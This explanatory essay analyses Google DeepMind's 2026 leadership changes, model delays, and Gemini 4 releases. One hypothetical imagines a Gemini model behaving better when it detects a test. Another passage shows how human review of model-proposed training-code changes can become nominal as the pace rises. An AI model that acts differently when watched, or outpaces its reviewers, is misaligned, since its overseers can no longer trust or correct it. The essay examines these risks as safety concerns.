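Google was struggling when the memos went out. In May it had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro, meant to compete with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and promised to release it in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google missed that date and another in mid-July. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Google's best released model behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

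Google delayed the model because of its performance, not out of caution. Internal tests had shown that it still lagged behind its rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google had focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding agents. Cai's sources also blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders.

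The delay is still useful evidence that a lab can release a model two months late and stay in the race, though labs often argue that they can't risk falling behind. Google held back its flagship for about two months to make it more competitive, and was near the front again by November. A safety test of the same length would not have improved the product in the same way, and Google's delay hurt morale.

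Google also lost some of its best-known researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and Jumper announced his move to Anthropic. On 5 August, Jeff Dean left with three other senior researchers, including Oriol Vinyals, to start Discovery Loop. The company, in which Google invested, aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had until recently led Gemini's development together, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

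Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because they had generous offers from rivals, were frustrated at being behind, and hoped to get rich when other labs went public. One engineer, who had long been working the 60-hour weeks Brin recommended in 2025, said that people burn out.

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, left for a different reason. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Turner spent months arguing against the deal internally and resigned in June. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and a group of DeepMind staff in London began trying to form a union. Better models might persuade engineers who want to win to stay, but they wouldn't address objections like Turner's.

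### Why he stepped aside

The company said that AGI was near and that Hassabis could do more about it without a lab to run. Reuters reported that Alphabet gave no details about what had prompted the changes or why they all came on the same day.

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody had pushed him out and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan another explanation, that Google was moving power from London to its headquarters in California and absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. But Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff on 6 August that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google, according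 to Cai. This slightly reduced the practical independence of DeepMind, which had already failed to win legal independence in 2021.

These explanations are compatible, because a scientist tired of managing and a company that wanted a more commercial manager could easily agree on the same change.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% that day. Investors learned about Hassabis's new job and Dean's departure within minutes of each other, so it is hard to tell from the fall how much they valued either man. The Information thought Hassabis's new job changed little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day.

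### What Hassabis can still decide

Good evidence supports that view. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year, and Hassabis wrote that the models had been in good hands "for a while". One engineer could not remember ever seeing Hassabis in the part of the office where people work on Gemini, though Google says he is often in the London office and regularly visits California.

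Hassabis apparently gave up more than the daily work of running the lab. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, which suggests that Hassabis can no longer overrule him, even on a launch.

Hassabis does not regain that power as chair. The chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. The memos give Hassabis an advisory role on models and research, with no veto over training or release. He may sit on the unnamed internal body that judges safety cases, but Google does not list its members.

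Suppose that in 2027 testers find signs that a new Gemini model behaves better when it detects a test, and Hassabis wants to delay its release by two months. As chair, he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, whereas as chief executive he could have ordered the delay himself, and Pichai would have had to overrule him to stop it. He might well succeed, since he and Kavukcuoglu are old colleagues and he could embarrass Google badly by resigning in protest, though he could do that only once.

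Hassabis now has more time to influence people outside the lab. In September DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Legg and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. It studies how AGI might affect science, education, policy and society, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. In one of the institute's first three essays, DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. They argue that competition may weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency and that regulation could help.

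This criticism is more specific than most of Hassabis's warnings about the race. It would be better evidence of the institute's independence if it were about Gemini.

### Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero"

At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu described his own aims to the Financial Times: "Being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Engineers use "priority zero" for work that comes before everything else. Mint reported that he also said AGI was still DeepMind's guiding ambition.

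Kavukcuoglu attributed some of Google's faster progress to recursive self-improvement but did not say how much the models were contributing. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that his remarks do not mean that Gemini can develop the next model by itself. Brin had used his influence as a founder to direct more resources to recursive self-improvement, according to one of Cai's sources.

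Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he meant the "soft" self-improvement that Hassabis described in May or something stronger. The difference matters because Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a critical level for models that speed up AI research. If self-improvement is already producing a jump in capability, Google ought to say how close Gemini is to that level.

Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of the danger of losing control, so he shares at least one of Hassabis's main worries. But people can keep overseeing the process while having very little time to check each change. Suppose ten engineers divide the work of approving every change that Gemini proposes to its own training code. If it proposes 2,000 changes a week, each engineer has to check 40 a day, which allows 12 minutes for each. At 20,000 a week, that falls to just over a minute.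 In both cases, Google could truthfully say that people had approved every change. It could hire more reviewers or consider fewer changes, but considering fewer would lose some of the speed that makes self-improvement attractive.

### Four models in seven weeks

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Seven weeks later, he announced the fourth model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

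| Model | Announced | Wider release | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Coding, office work and cyber defence |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | Cyber security and very long tasks |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | Fast, cheap everyday work by agents |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November, to paying users | Complex coding and analysis at lower cost |

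Albergotti estimated that in August Google's models were about six months behind the best in coding. According to Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*, Google said in November that Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and third on its general index. Companies choose which results to advertise, but even so, Google had recovered quickly.

Google first released Argon to trusted cyber-security specialists and took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. Before giving everyone access, it wanted to strengthen its sandboxes, its monitoring for misalignment, and its defences against misuse and prompt injection, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google also gave Carbon to selected specialists first. Google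 released each model to the public 13 days after announcing it.

This is fairly close to what Hassabis had recommended in July, and it happened under his successor. Google also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the government had forced Anthropic to disable a model in June.

Google released Neon to paying customers on the day it announced it, even though it reported that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon at finding security holes in software, 90.5% against 88.2% on the same benchmark. The faster release may have been reasonable, because Google reserved a special cyber-security version of Neon for trusted specialists and had three earlier releases to learn from. But it also shows how easily a lab can shorten a voluntary precaution as it speeds up.

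### The cost of staying at the frontier

Mathur reports that Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, up from the $190 billion it had planned before July. The new figure is more than 300 times what it reportedly paid for DeepMind. According to Albergotti, record investment had already pushed Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, below zero for the first time since Google went public in 2004.

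Investors who have paid for these computers want a return, which makes it harder for Google to slow down. But a pause in training new models would not leave the computers idle. Google has too few AI chips to satisfy both DeepMind and its cloud business, and a source told Cai that the two had argued over how to share them. Cloud revenue had grown by 82%, so Google could probably sell much of the computing power a pause freed up. The greater loss would come later, if customers left for rivals with better models. A pause that also covered those rivals would prevent most of that loss.

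Google might therefore lose less from a coordinated slowdown than its spending suggests. In reports of his interview, Kavukcuoglu says nothing about a slowdown or Hassabis's Standards Body, though the newspaper may not have asked. In September Legg said that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety and that Amodei's call to slow down was worth considering, 凤凰网 reported. Manyika said that the only AI race Google wanted to join was one to get the technology right. But neither they nor Hassabis has the final say over Gemini, so a rival would need to hear a promise to pause from Kavukcuoglu or Pichai before trusting it.
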